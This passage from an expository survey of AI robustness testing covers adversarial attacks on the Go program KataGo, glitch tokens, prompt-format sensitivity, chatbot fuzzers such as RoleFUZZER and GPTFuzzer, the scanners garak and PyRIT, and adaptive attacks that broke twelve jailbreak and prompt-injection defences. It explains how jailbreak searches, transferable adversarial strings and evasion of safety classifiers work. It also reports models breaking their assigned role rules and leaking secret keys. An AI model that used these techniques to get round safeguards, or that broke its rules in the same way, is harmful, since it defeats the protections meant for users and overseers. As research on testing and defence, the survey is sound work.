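| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Retrained KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
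| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network receives this rule as part of its input, so it has the information needed to avoid the mistake.

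Wu added positions from both of the December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng's team then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days, using less than 1% of the computation used to train the May version. The retrained attacker won 75% of its games with a larger ring of a different shape.

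The second defence was a form of adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but at 4,096 visits it lost most of its games to the ninth, which had trained against it. The fresh attacker had never played the intermediate versions and still learned to capture rings. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, though, so the defence did protect KataGo against that attacker when KataGo searched deeply. The training seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the version from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the final version.

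The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. Wu had suspected that this led it to learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng's team trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

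The transformer didn't remove the weakness. The original opponent, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits, and a retrained opponent won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is high partly because it includes training the original opponent. The extra training alone took about three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer. The transformer was also weaker than a convolutional program given the same computation per move. According to Tseng and colleagues, a separate study of a hybrid design found that it handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but still got some wrong. A much deeper transformer might also do better.

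All three defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and training against a known attack took little compute compared with finding a new one. A person can defend against the different rings in much the same way, by capturing the small group inside, but the retrained networks didn't generalise from one shape to the next. These results may not apply to current versions of KataGo, because in May 2024 the project began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng's team did not test.

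### From Go to other systems

The case shows that a system can have very high average skill and still have a systematic blind spot. Tseng and colleagues proposed calling a system "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never find a moment when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do much better. None of the Go programs meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring nearly every time.

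Tseng's team also argued that robustness will probably be harder to achieve elsewhere, since Go programs are superhuman and an attacker can make only legal moves. This is less certain, because a Go attacker has a hundred or more moves to steer the game and a single captured group can decide it, whereas someone attacking an image classifier usually submits one picture. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. The Go results also don't show whether more capable chatbots resist attack better than less capable ones, since that requires comparing chatbots.

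Self-play is one reason Go might be a special case. An idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter a plan that a strong player would consider foolish. After the transformer also failed, Tseng's team thought self-play was the most likely remaining cause, but they did not test this by training a program another way. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence about models that learn from photographs or human writing. However, a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, since the retrained programs had trained on many rings and still failed on new ones. Training against a varied population of players might work better.

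*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that predict the next chess move from the moves so far. The attacker may play only legal moves, and the model fails if it replies with an illegal one, so the oracle is as exact as in Go. In one attack, the attacker finds the model's most probable illegal reply to each legal move, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30 for three possible moves, the attacker plays the third.

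Another objection to the Go result is that the attackers had unusually good access. They could run KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the opponent they trained played about a million games against a program that never changed. A company could limit queries, or update its program when somebody keeps winning in the same way. Such limits would be less effective against more efficient searches. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents a method called MADRID that looks for situations in which a trained player does badly, without first training an opponent. Limits on access also do little once somebody has found and described a weakness. Pelrine beat a bot 14 times without access to its network, using only the idea of building a ring.

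## Strange tokens, typos and formatting in language models

KataGo lost to opponents trained specifically to beat it, but language models can also fail on text that nobody meant as an attack, such as a user name, a misspelt word, or a dash where most people would type a colon. Some of these failures start when software turns the text into numbers, before the model processes it.

A language model's tokenizer is software that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model the number of each token. The model looks up each number in a table to get the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them along with the model's other weights.

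A small change in spelling can greatly change the tokens a model receives. A tokenizer might have a single token for "restaurant" but split "restuarant" into "rest", "uar" and "ant". Models usually handle such typos well, because their training text is full of typos and the pieces also appear in other words. They are less reliable when a string has its own token but almost never appeared in the training text.

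### How a user name became a token

Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. If the sample contains "low" 500 times and "lot" 300 times, the method first merges "l" and "o", which occur together 800 times, and then "lo" and "w". Any string that occurs often enough gets its own token, even if every occurrence comes from one website.

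The developers then train the model, often on different text. If they have removed that website as junk, the token stays in the vocabulary but appears in almost no training examples, so its embedding is barely adjusted. When a user types the string, the model receives an embedding that carries little learned meaning. A rarer user name would cause less trouble, because the tokenizer would split it into familiar pieces.

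Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described a set of these strings, now called glitch tokens. They noticed some odd tokens close to the average embedding of the vocabulary while grouping tokens by the similarity of their embeddings. When they asked GPT-3 models to repeat these tokens, the models often produced something else, including insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should have removed all randomness.

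"SolidGoldMagikarp" is the best-known strange token. According to an archived thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT reliably repeated it as "distribute", while an older model, text-davinci-002, reliably said "disperse". The user who reported this used such differences to work out which models were built on the same base.

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* reports that the string was the name of a Reddit user. Other glitch tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", came from the code of shopping websites. ChatGPT seemed to have been patched by 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, although an older model still behaved strangely. That June, Willison (2023) noted that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token probably comes from the name of a user with 163,477 posts on a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards.

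### Checking the whole vocabulary

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so a tester can check every token in it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, did this in three stages. They first analysed the tokenizer, for example by converting each token to text and back to see whether the same token returned. Ordinary text cannot produce a token that fails this test.

Next they looked for embeddings that training had barely touched. Some vocabulary entries are known to be unused, and their embeddings show what an untrained one looks like in that model. If $u_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $\bar{u}$ is the average embedding of the unused entries, one measure of the difference is

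$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot \bar{u}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u} \rVert}.$$

A value near zero means that the two lists point in almost the same direction, so the token is a candidate. Finally, they asked the model to repeat each of the leading candidates and confirmed those to which it gave a very low probability. Repetition is an unusually good oracle for a language model because the right answer is indisputable.

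Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary was badly under-trained. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is 128 to 1,280 tokens. The main fix is to build the tokenizer from the same kind of text that the model will train on. Developers can also check for under-trained tokens before release and remove them, or block them in users' input. The newest models they covered were GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all from the first half of 2024, so the percentages may not hold for vocabularies built since then.

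### CheckList and the consistency rate

Typos and rewordings are far more common in ordinary use than glitch tokens. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a systematic way to test how language models handle them in their 2020 paper, *Beyond Accuracy*. Their tool, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid, with abilities such as handling negation in the rows and three types of test in the columns.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To test negation in a model that rates text as positive or negative, the tester fills in a template to produce sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of which the model should rate as negative. An invariance test, a form of metamorphic testing, makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. In a directional expectation test, the answer may change, but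 only in one direction. For example, adding a compliment to the end of a message shouldn't make its rating more negative.

In a user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team that had already tested its commercial product extensively also found new bugs with CheckList.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same approach to models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Like any metamorphic test, an invariance test can pass a model that is consistently wrong, so a tester needs two numbers. Suppose two imaginary models each get the same sum in five wordings:

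| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What is 48 plus 37? | 85 | 75 |
| what is 48 puls 37 | 85 | 75 |
| Add 37 to 48. | 85 | 75 |
| Mia has 48 coins and finds 37 more. How many does she have? | 75 | 75 |
| It is raining. What is 48 plus 37? | 85 | 75 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, 80% for model A and 0% for model B. The consistency rate can be defined as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. If $n$ is the number of wordings and $n_a$ the number that got answer $a$, then

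$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Five wordings make ten pairs. Model A gives the same answer to four of the wordings, so six pairs match and its consistency is 60%. Model B's consistency is 100%, even though it is always wrong.

The difference matters more over many sums. Suppose two models are given 100 sums, each worded in five ways. Model A fails exactly one wording of every sum, while model B gets 80 sums right in every wording and gives the same wrong answer to every wording of the other 20. Both are 80% accurate, but model A is 60% consistent and model B is 100% consistent, so only model A is brittle. Someone using model B could learn which sums to avoid, but with model A any sum might go wrong.

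The tester should also ask the question five times in the same wording to measure how much the chatbot's answers vary at random. If those answers agree 90% of the time and the answers to reworded questions agree 60% of the time, randomness accounts for 10 points of the disagreement and rewording for the other 30.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

People who compare language models usually choose one prompt layout and rarely mention it. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much that choice matters. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent layouts by changing capital letters, spacing, the mark between a label and its text, and the numbering of options, while keeping the words of the task the same. For example, the labels "Passage:" and "Answer:" might become "PASSAGE -" and "ANSWER -".

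A model's sensitivity to prompt layout can be measured by the spread, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. Testing every layout on every question would take too long, so the search adapts a method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Half of the testing budget goes to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst. To find the best, the method tries each layout on a few questions, then runs more questions on the layouts that might be the best.

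The median spread across models and settings was 7.5 percentage points with ten random layouts for each of 53 tasks, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. A search over 320 layouts on GPT-3.5 found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples in the prompt and training to follow instructions.

Some of the typical spread may be due to chance. If ten equally good layouts were each tested on a separate set of 1,000 questions, with accuracy around 50%, the best and worst would differ by about five points. Sclar and colleagues tested every layout on the same questions, which should reduce the effect of chance, and chance can't produce a spread anywhere near 76 points.

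A prompt's layout can change which model looks better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points with a different layout. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, so testers can't solve the problem by agreeing on a single layout. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores across layouts.

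### Cats and arithmetic

An added sentence gives a model more text to misinterpret than a changed colon does. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) studied a model that answered questions by choosing operations such as "last" or "min". The researchers identified the words that influenced its choices, then added irrelevant phrases containing those words to the questions. Four such phrases together cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Irrelevant phrases made from words that had little influence on its choices cut it only to 27.1%.

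In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched for attacks on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper non-reasoning model, and relied on the attacks transferring to reasoning models. GPT-4o altered a maths problem, V3 answered it, and a judge model compared the answer with the known solution. The loop, called CatAttack, ran up to 20 times per problem.

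It found changes that misled V3 on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved. Of these, 114 also led DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to wrong answers. People then checked the 114 by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original problem. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine failures, less than half of the 114 that the automatic judge had counted.

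The team took three sentences from these and added each one to 225 new problems. The sentences could follow any problem. They were advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a possible answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%.

These threefold increases exaggerate the sentences' effect, because a problem counted as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. At an error rate of 1.5%, three independent tries would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time even if the sentences had no effect. The figures for single sentences are fairer, and for R1 they were 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 times the normal error rate. If the results are listed in the same order as the paper's examples, the remark about cats did not raise R1's error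 rate, although the abstract claims that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The sentences also differ in how harmless they are. Advice to save 20% of earnings could be mistaken for part of a problem about a shop's income, and a suggested answer might mislead a person too. The team reported that the suggested answer was the most effective of the three.

Models also gave longer answers. R1's answer grew to more than 1.5 times its original length in 28.0% of cases, and OpenAI's o1's did in 26.4%. Some of this would have happened anyway, since answers to an unaltered problem vary in length. Longer answers cost the operator more money even when they are right.

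### Which faults have shrunk

Glitch tokens result from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text. Inserting a hyphen or a space in the string usually avoids the problem, because the tokenizer then produces different tokens. Sensitivity to layout more likely comes from the training data, where some layouts are far more common than others. This would explain why the best layout differs from model to model. When a model interprets an extra sentence correctly but uses it where it doesn't belong, the fault is in its reasoning.

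Models have improved most clearly at resisting irrelevant text. The 2018 model lost nine-tenths of its correct answers, while R1 lost about 3%, even on the combined count. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 2018 researchers could see which words their model relied on. Developers have known how to prevent glitch tokens since 2024 at the latest, but Land and Bartolo's figures don't show how many have done so. The evidence on layout is the least encouraging, because the larger models of 2023 still had the problem.

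### Fuzzing with difficult users

Companies often give a model a role, such as tutor or interviewer, with written rules. A tutor's rules might forbid handing over a finished solution. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow such rules when users are impatient or insistent but aren't trying to get dangerous material.

RoleFUZZER is a coverage-guided fuzzer that measures coverage of user behaviour and needs no access to neurons. Its 64-cell grid combines four kinds of request, four ways of dealing with the model and four rules. For each conversation, a planner model picks a cell that needs more testing and generates a user whose goal conflicts with one rule, such as a student with a quiz in a few minutes. A second model plays the user, and a third rejects turns that no real person would write. If a scenario leads to a violation, the planner mutates it by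 changing how hard the user pushes or moving the same conflict to another subject.

The oracle is a fourth model, which rates every reply against every rule as full adherence, a partial deviation or a clear breach. It gave the same rating as a human annotator 76.1% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 77.0% of the time. For an agent that edits customer records, the researchers could also check the saved records with ordinary code. The results closely matched the oracle's ratings on three of the four rules. The check was little use on the fourth, because most breaches were steps the agent had skipped, which could not be detected from the records.

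Each model had 240 conversations in each role, with up to eight user turns per conversation. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one clear breach of the rule.

| Role and rule | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-31B-it | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor: do not give the solution | 83.6% | 27.8% | 40.8% |
| Tutor: keep student information private | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Financial adviser: act in the client's interest | 37.3% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
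| Interviewer: keep to a structured assessment | 81.1% | 11.1% | 19.0% |
| Game villain: respect the player's safety signals | 58.0% | 62.4% | 3.8% |
| Game villain: stay in character | 4.0% | 19.7% | 73.0% |

Most breaches occurred where a rule required the model to withhold something the user wanted. When playing the villain, Qwen and Gemma often carried on after the player had signalled discomfort, while Claude Haiku seldom did so but kept stepping out of the role. A developer who pushes a model away from one of these opposite failures might well cause the other.

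The planner designs users who push the model to break a rule, and from the start it uses close to half its budget on variants of scenarios that have already caused problems, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary students get their homework done for them. The models are also relatively small, and the researchers limited them to minimal reasoning, so a larger model with more reasoning might do better.

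The grid seems to have been worth the effort. The same number of conversations covered at least 89% of the cells with it, but only 39 to 69% without it. Using the grid also turned up 26% more types of failure, which is better evidence for the value of coverage than most studies of neurons have produced. Much of the gain in coverage came from having a list of behaviours to work through, since choosing cells at random also covered most of the grid. In the campaigns where random choice passed 90%, however, it took an average of 193 conversations to get there, compared with 116 for the guided search.

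## Fuzzers for chatbots

RoleFUZZER belongs to a family of chatbot fuzzers that began in 2023 with tools for finding jailbreaks. These fuzzers follow the same basic loop as AFL, with most of its parts changed. Flipping random bytes in a request mostly produces typos, so a language model mutates the requests instead, and a judge's score usually replaces both crashes and coverage.

### The loop with a harmless rule

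Suppose a company tells its chatbot to answer only in lower case, and a tester wants to find requests that make it break the rule. The tester starts with a pool of seeds, such as a few dozen ordinary questions. Ghate and colleagues took the seeds for three of their roles from real conversations between people and chatbots.

In each round, the fuzzer picks a seed and a second model rewrites it, perhaps by changing the subject or asking for more detail. The chatbot answers the new request, and the judge scores the answer. For this rule, the judge can be a line of code that looks for capital letters. Because a chatbot's answers vary from run to run, the fuzzer sends each request ten times and uses the share of answers containing a capital as the score. Part of an imaginary session might look like this:

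| Request | Answers with a capital | What the fuzzer does |
|---|---|---|
| Name three European rivers | 0 of 10 | Starts from it (the seed) |
| Name three long European rivers | 0 of 10 | Discards it |
| Name three space agencies | 2 of 10 | Keeps it for further rewriting |
| Name three space agencies and their abbreviations | 7 of 10 | Keeps it and reports a reliable failure |

The third request gets the chatbot to break the rule only occasionally, but the fuzzer needs it to reach the fourth, just as AFL needed an ordinary date in February to reach the leap-year bug.

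As the pool grows, the fuzzer has to divide its tries between seeds that have done well and seeds it has hardly tested. One common rule gives each seed $i$ the priority

$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average score of the requests made from that seed, $n_i$ is the number of times the fuzzer has picked it, $N$ is the total number of picks, and $c$ sets how strongly the fuzzer favours seeds with few picks. Suppose $c$ is 0.5, seed A averages 0.3 after 50 picks, and seed B averages 0.2 after two. Seed A's priority is 0.44 and seed B's is 0.90, so the fuzzer picks B. If B still averages 0.2 after 20 more picks, its priority falls to 0.42 while A's is 0.45, and the fuzzer returns to A.

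A search that follows the judge's score tends to produce many variations of the first request that works. This one might find a hundred requests for abbreviations but miss that the chatbot also capitalizes nouns when it writes German. RoleFUZZER's grid of user behaviours is partly meant to prevent this. Its results also show that mutated scenarios often cause the same failure as the original. When a scenario had made Qwen3-32B clearly break one of the interviewer's rules, 61% of the mutated versions made it break the same rule. For Claude Haiku 4.5 as the game villain, the figure was 86%. But both models broke some of these rules so often that fresh scenarios might have caused the same failures nearly as often.

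### The first jailbreak searches

In *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the fuzzing loop to jailbreaks, using existing human-written prompts as seeds. They first released the tool in September 2023 as GPTFuzzer and reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from weak seeds. The prompts it generated also worked on other models, and both open and commercial models remained vulnerable after safety training.

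Two months before GPTFuzzer, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published a white-box search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used the gradients of open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Then they tried the strings on commercial chatbots whose weights they couldn't see. By trying several strings on each request, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM 2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Without any added string, the success rates were 1.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.0% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may have been especially vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and probably shared some of its weaknesses.

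The team warned the developers before publishing. According to Wired's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots* (2023), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic blocked the published strings but had no general fix. Blocking specific strings is like patching a program to reject one file that crashes it. The bug remains, and the search can produce another file that triggers it.

### garak and PyRIT

Testers who don't want to build their own search can use a scanner. In 2023, Leon Derczynski started garak, an open-source scanner that Nvidia now maintains. Its design resembles that of network vulnerability scanners. A generator connects to the model, and probes send the model prompts. Each probe targets one kind of weakness, such as glitch tokens or leaked training data. Detectors then check the replies for signs of failure, some by looking for particular words and others by using a trained classifier. The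 report gives the share of replies that passed for each pair of probe and detector, and a separate log lists the failures. Some probes adapt to the model's replies, but most send a fixed set of prompts.

Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024 as a set of components for professional testers. It includes datasets of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form, connections to the systems under test, scorers that judge the replies, and a memory that stores every exchange. The tester combines these into an attack, which can run over many conversation turns. One available attack is a version of GPTFuzzer. Microsoft reported that in one test of a Copilot product, its staff generated and scored several thousand prompts in hours instead of weeks. It also stressed that the tool does not replace manual testing.

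A logged failure is good evidence once a person has read the reply and reproduced it, but a clean report is much weaker. Suppose a probe sends 100 prompts five times each, and the detector flags none of the 500 replies. If all the replies were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the true failure rate on prompts of this kind was below about 0.6%. But five replies to the same prompt are likely to be similar. In the worst case, the scan amounts to only 100 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 3%. Both figures assume that the detector misses nothing, and neither applies to an attacker who writes a different kind of prompt.

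### What a success rate measures

Judges make mistakes in both directions, and when real successes are rare, even a small share of false alarms can swamp them. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

$$m = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed. The judge catches nine of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 failures, or about 50. It reports 59 successes, a rate of 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%. If 20 attempts succeed against another model, the judge reports about 67. The second model is twice as vulnerable, but the two scores are nearly the same. The problem almost disappears at high success rates, since 800 real successes would produce a count of about 730.

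A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for $p$, which gives $p = (m-f)/(s-f)$. With the numbers above, the result is about 1%. However, if the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 4% instead of 5%, the result becomes 2.2%, and at 6% it is negative. For rare failures, having a person read all 59 flagged replies is better.

An error rate of 5% is not unusually high for a judge. RoleFUZZER's judge agreed with human annotators on 90.7% of clear breaches. Ghate and colleagues had two other language models rejudge every conversation, and the new verdicts matched the original judge's 86% and 79% of the time.

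Repeated tries raise the success rate, but they also give the judge more chances to be wrong. As with the fake road signs, if each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. If $p is instead the judge's false-alarm rate per try, the same formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm on a request that never really succeeds.

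| Tries per request | At least one real success, at 1% per try | At least one false alarm, at 5% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% |

A fuzzer that stops at the first reply its judge flags could thus report success on nearly every request without breaking the model. The search may also make the judge's errors more frequent, because it keeps and rewrites whatever scores well. CatAttack, which searched for misleading sentences to add to maths problems, had this difficulty, and fewer than half of its final successes were genuine.

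Repeated attempts are rarely independent. Suppose single attempts succeed 10% of the time. If every request has a 10% chance on each attempt, ten attempts will succeed on 65% of requests. If instead one request in ten always works and the others never do, ten attempts will succeed on only 10%. The single-attempt rate is the same in both cases, so a useful report gives the success rate for several numbers of attempts. Trying several of the strings from Zou's team, instead of just one, raised the share of requests that worked on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 86.6%.

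Even with a perfect judge and a fixed number of tries, two studies that report only a model's name may have tested different versions of it. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues gave models a secret key and told them not to reveal it. They then made 1,000 attempts on each model with 16 kinds of attack and counted how often the key appeared in the reply. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it 4.63% of the time, and the next version 16.11%.

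Open models vary too, because people often run them in compressed form. CodeLlama, a model for writing code, revealed the key in 18.21% of attempts at full precision and in 69.52% when compressed to 2 bits per number. But compression lowered Llama 2's rate from 6.14% to 1.61%. The software also matters, since two 8-bit copies of CodeLlama from different distributors had rates of 14.29% and 63.27%.

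These measurements accompany a review of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security, which Evertz and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine methodological pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. The most common was failing to identify the exact model version, which affected 62 papers wholly or partly. None of them discussed it. This omission makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't make it wrong. Other pitfalls cast more doubt on the conclusions. Thirty-four papers generalized, or probably did, to models they hadn't tested, and 15 used, or probably used, unchecked labels from a language model for at least part of their work.

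### Why refusals are brittle

A model that refuses a dangerous request but complies when someone rewords it evidently hasn't learned a rule that covers the request's meaning. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations.

They called the first weakness "competing objectives". Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can look for a request where refusing conflicts with one of the other two. The chatbot that must write only in lower case faces a harmless conflict of this kind when someone asks for the chemical symbol for sodium. The correct answer is "Na", so the chatbot must either break its rule or give a wrong answer.

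The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a kind of request that safety training never covered, and answer it like any other. If the lower-case chatbot practised its rule only in English, for example, it might still capitalize nouns in German. On this account, a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways, because it understands more kinds of unusual text. Wei and his co-authors concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

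They used the two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The attacks succeeded on every request in a set taken from the developers' own safety tests. This is strong evidence that the ideas help people find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they explain why the jailbreaks work. An attack inspired by a theory can work for some other reason, as the debate over linearity in image classifiers showed.

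In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported a more specific weakness in safety training, which mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so a reply that opens as a refusal usually continues as one. Much of the apparent effect of safety training can therefore come from the opening words alone. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to about 69% of harmful requests, but to only about 16% when the researchers started its reply with "I cannot".

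A model that relies on the first words of its reply to stay safe has little protection if an attacker can change how the reply begins. Qi's team tried to correct this by training a model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the string search by Zou's team then succeeded about 19% of the time, down from about 66%. The drop supports the explanation that safety training is shallow, but the remaining 19% suggests that this is only part of the problem.

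### Twelve defences, tested again

Developers have proposed many defences for language models, but have tested most of them only with fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches. Image researchers had learned by 2018 that such tests exaggerate a defence's strength. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed the same for language models. They took twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one.

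Their main tool was a fuzzer. One model rewrote earlier attempts, the target responded, and a second model scored the result from 1 to 10. A yes-or-no verdict would not have shown whether attempts were improving. The rewriting model received past attempts with their scores, whereas RoleFUZZER hides the scores from its simulated users so that they behave like real ones. For some defences, the team instead used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an attacking model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They used the string search from Zou's team on only one defence, because gradient methods are still unreliable on text and need many queries, about 256,000 for a single 20-token string.

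| Defence | How it works | Fixed or weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injections | 62% | 100% |
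| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Safety classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Safety classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Safety classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Safety classifier | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | 0% | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs an agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

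A safety classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The weaker-attack figures for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel come from the paper's chart, as transcribed by Glama (2025). The weaker-attack column doesn't always match the developers' claims; MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, had reported 2%. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Seven of the defences, including all four classifiers, were tested on an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace containing hidden instructions meant to redirect the agent.

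The team checked the successes by hand because their attackers sometimes scored well without beating the defence. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the model print a chosen phrase, one attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so this was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ. People in a prize contest the team organized also beat every defence they faced.

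The underlying model made a large difference. With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A scanner that sent only the fixed attack would have found no vulnerability in that model. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded in every scenario. Successful searches typically needed 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

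Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences based on prompting made models no more robust. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't fully fit this conclusion, because Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, the choice of scenarios alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the search's results vary a lot from run to run, and the team ran it only once per scenario. They expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well.

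Some of the classifiers also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The Gemini agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence. PIGuard resisted the search comparatively well, but with either it or Protect AI the agent completed only 39%. With PromptGuard the agent completed 72%, but PromptGuard hardly slowed the search.

The attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. They could see how confident a classifier was in each verdict and make up to 800 queries per scenario without being banned. Knowing how a defence worked helped but wasn't essential, since on Llama 3.3 the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Someone planning a prompt injection can often practise on their own copy of a product before targeting a victim, so limiting queries may not help much.

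Training against attacks failed here because the developers prepared the attacks beforehand, and the models didn't generalize to new ones. Madry's team searched for new attacks throughout training, but this is harder with text because no search method for language models is yet as computationally efficient and reliable as projected gradient descent is for images.

The team left out one promising group of defences, in which an agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't add a step to a fixed plan, so most of the chosen attacks were certain to fail. However, these designs suit only tasks whose steps don't depend on the content of the text. Such an agent could forward an email to a colleague, but it couldn't carry out the requests in the email.

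## The FAR.AI leaderboard

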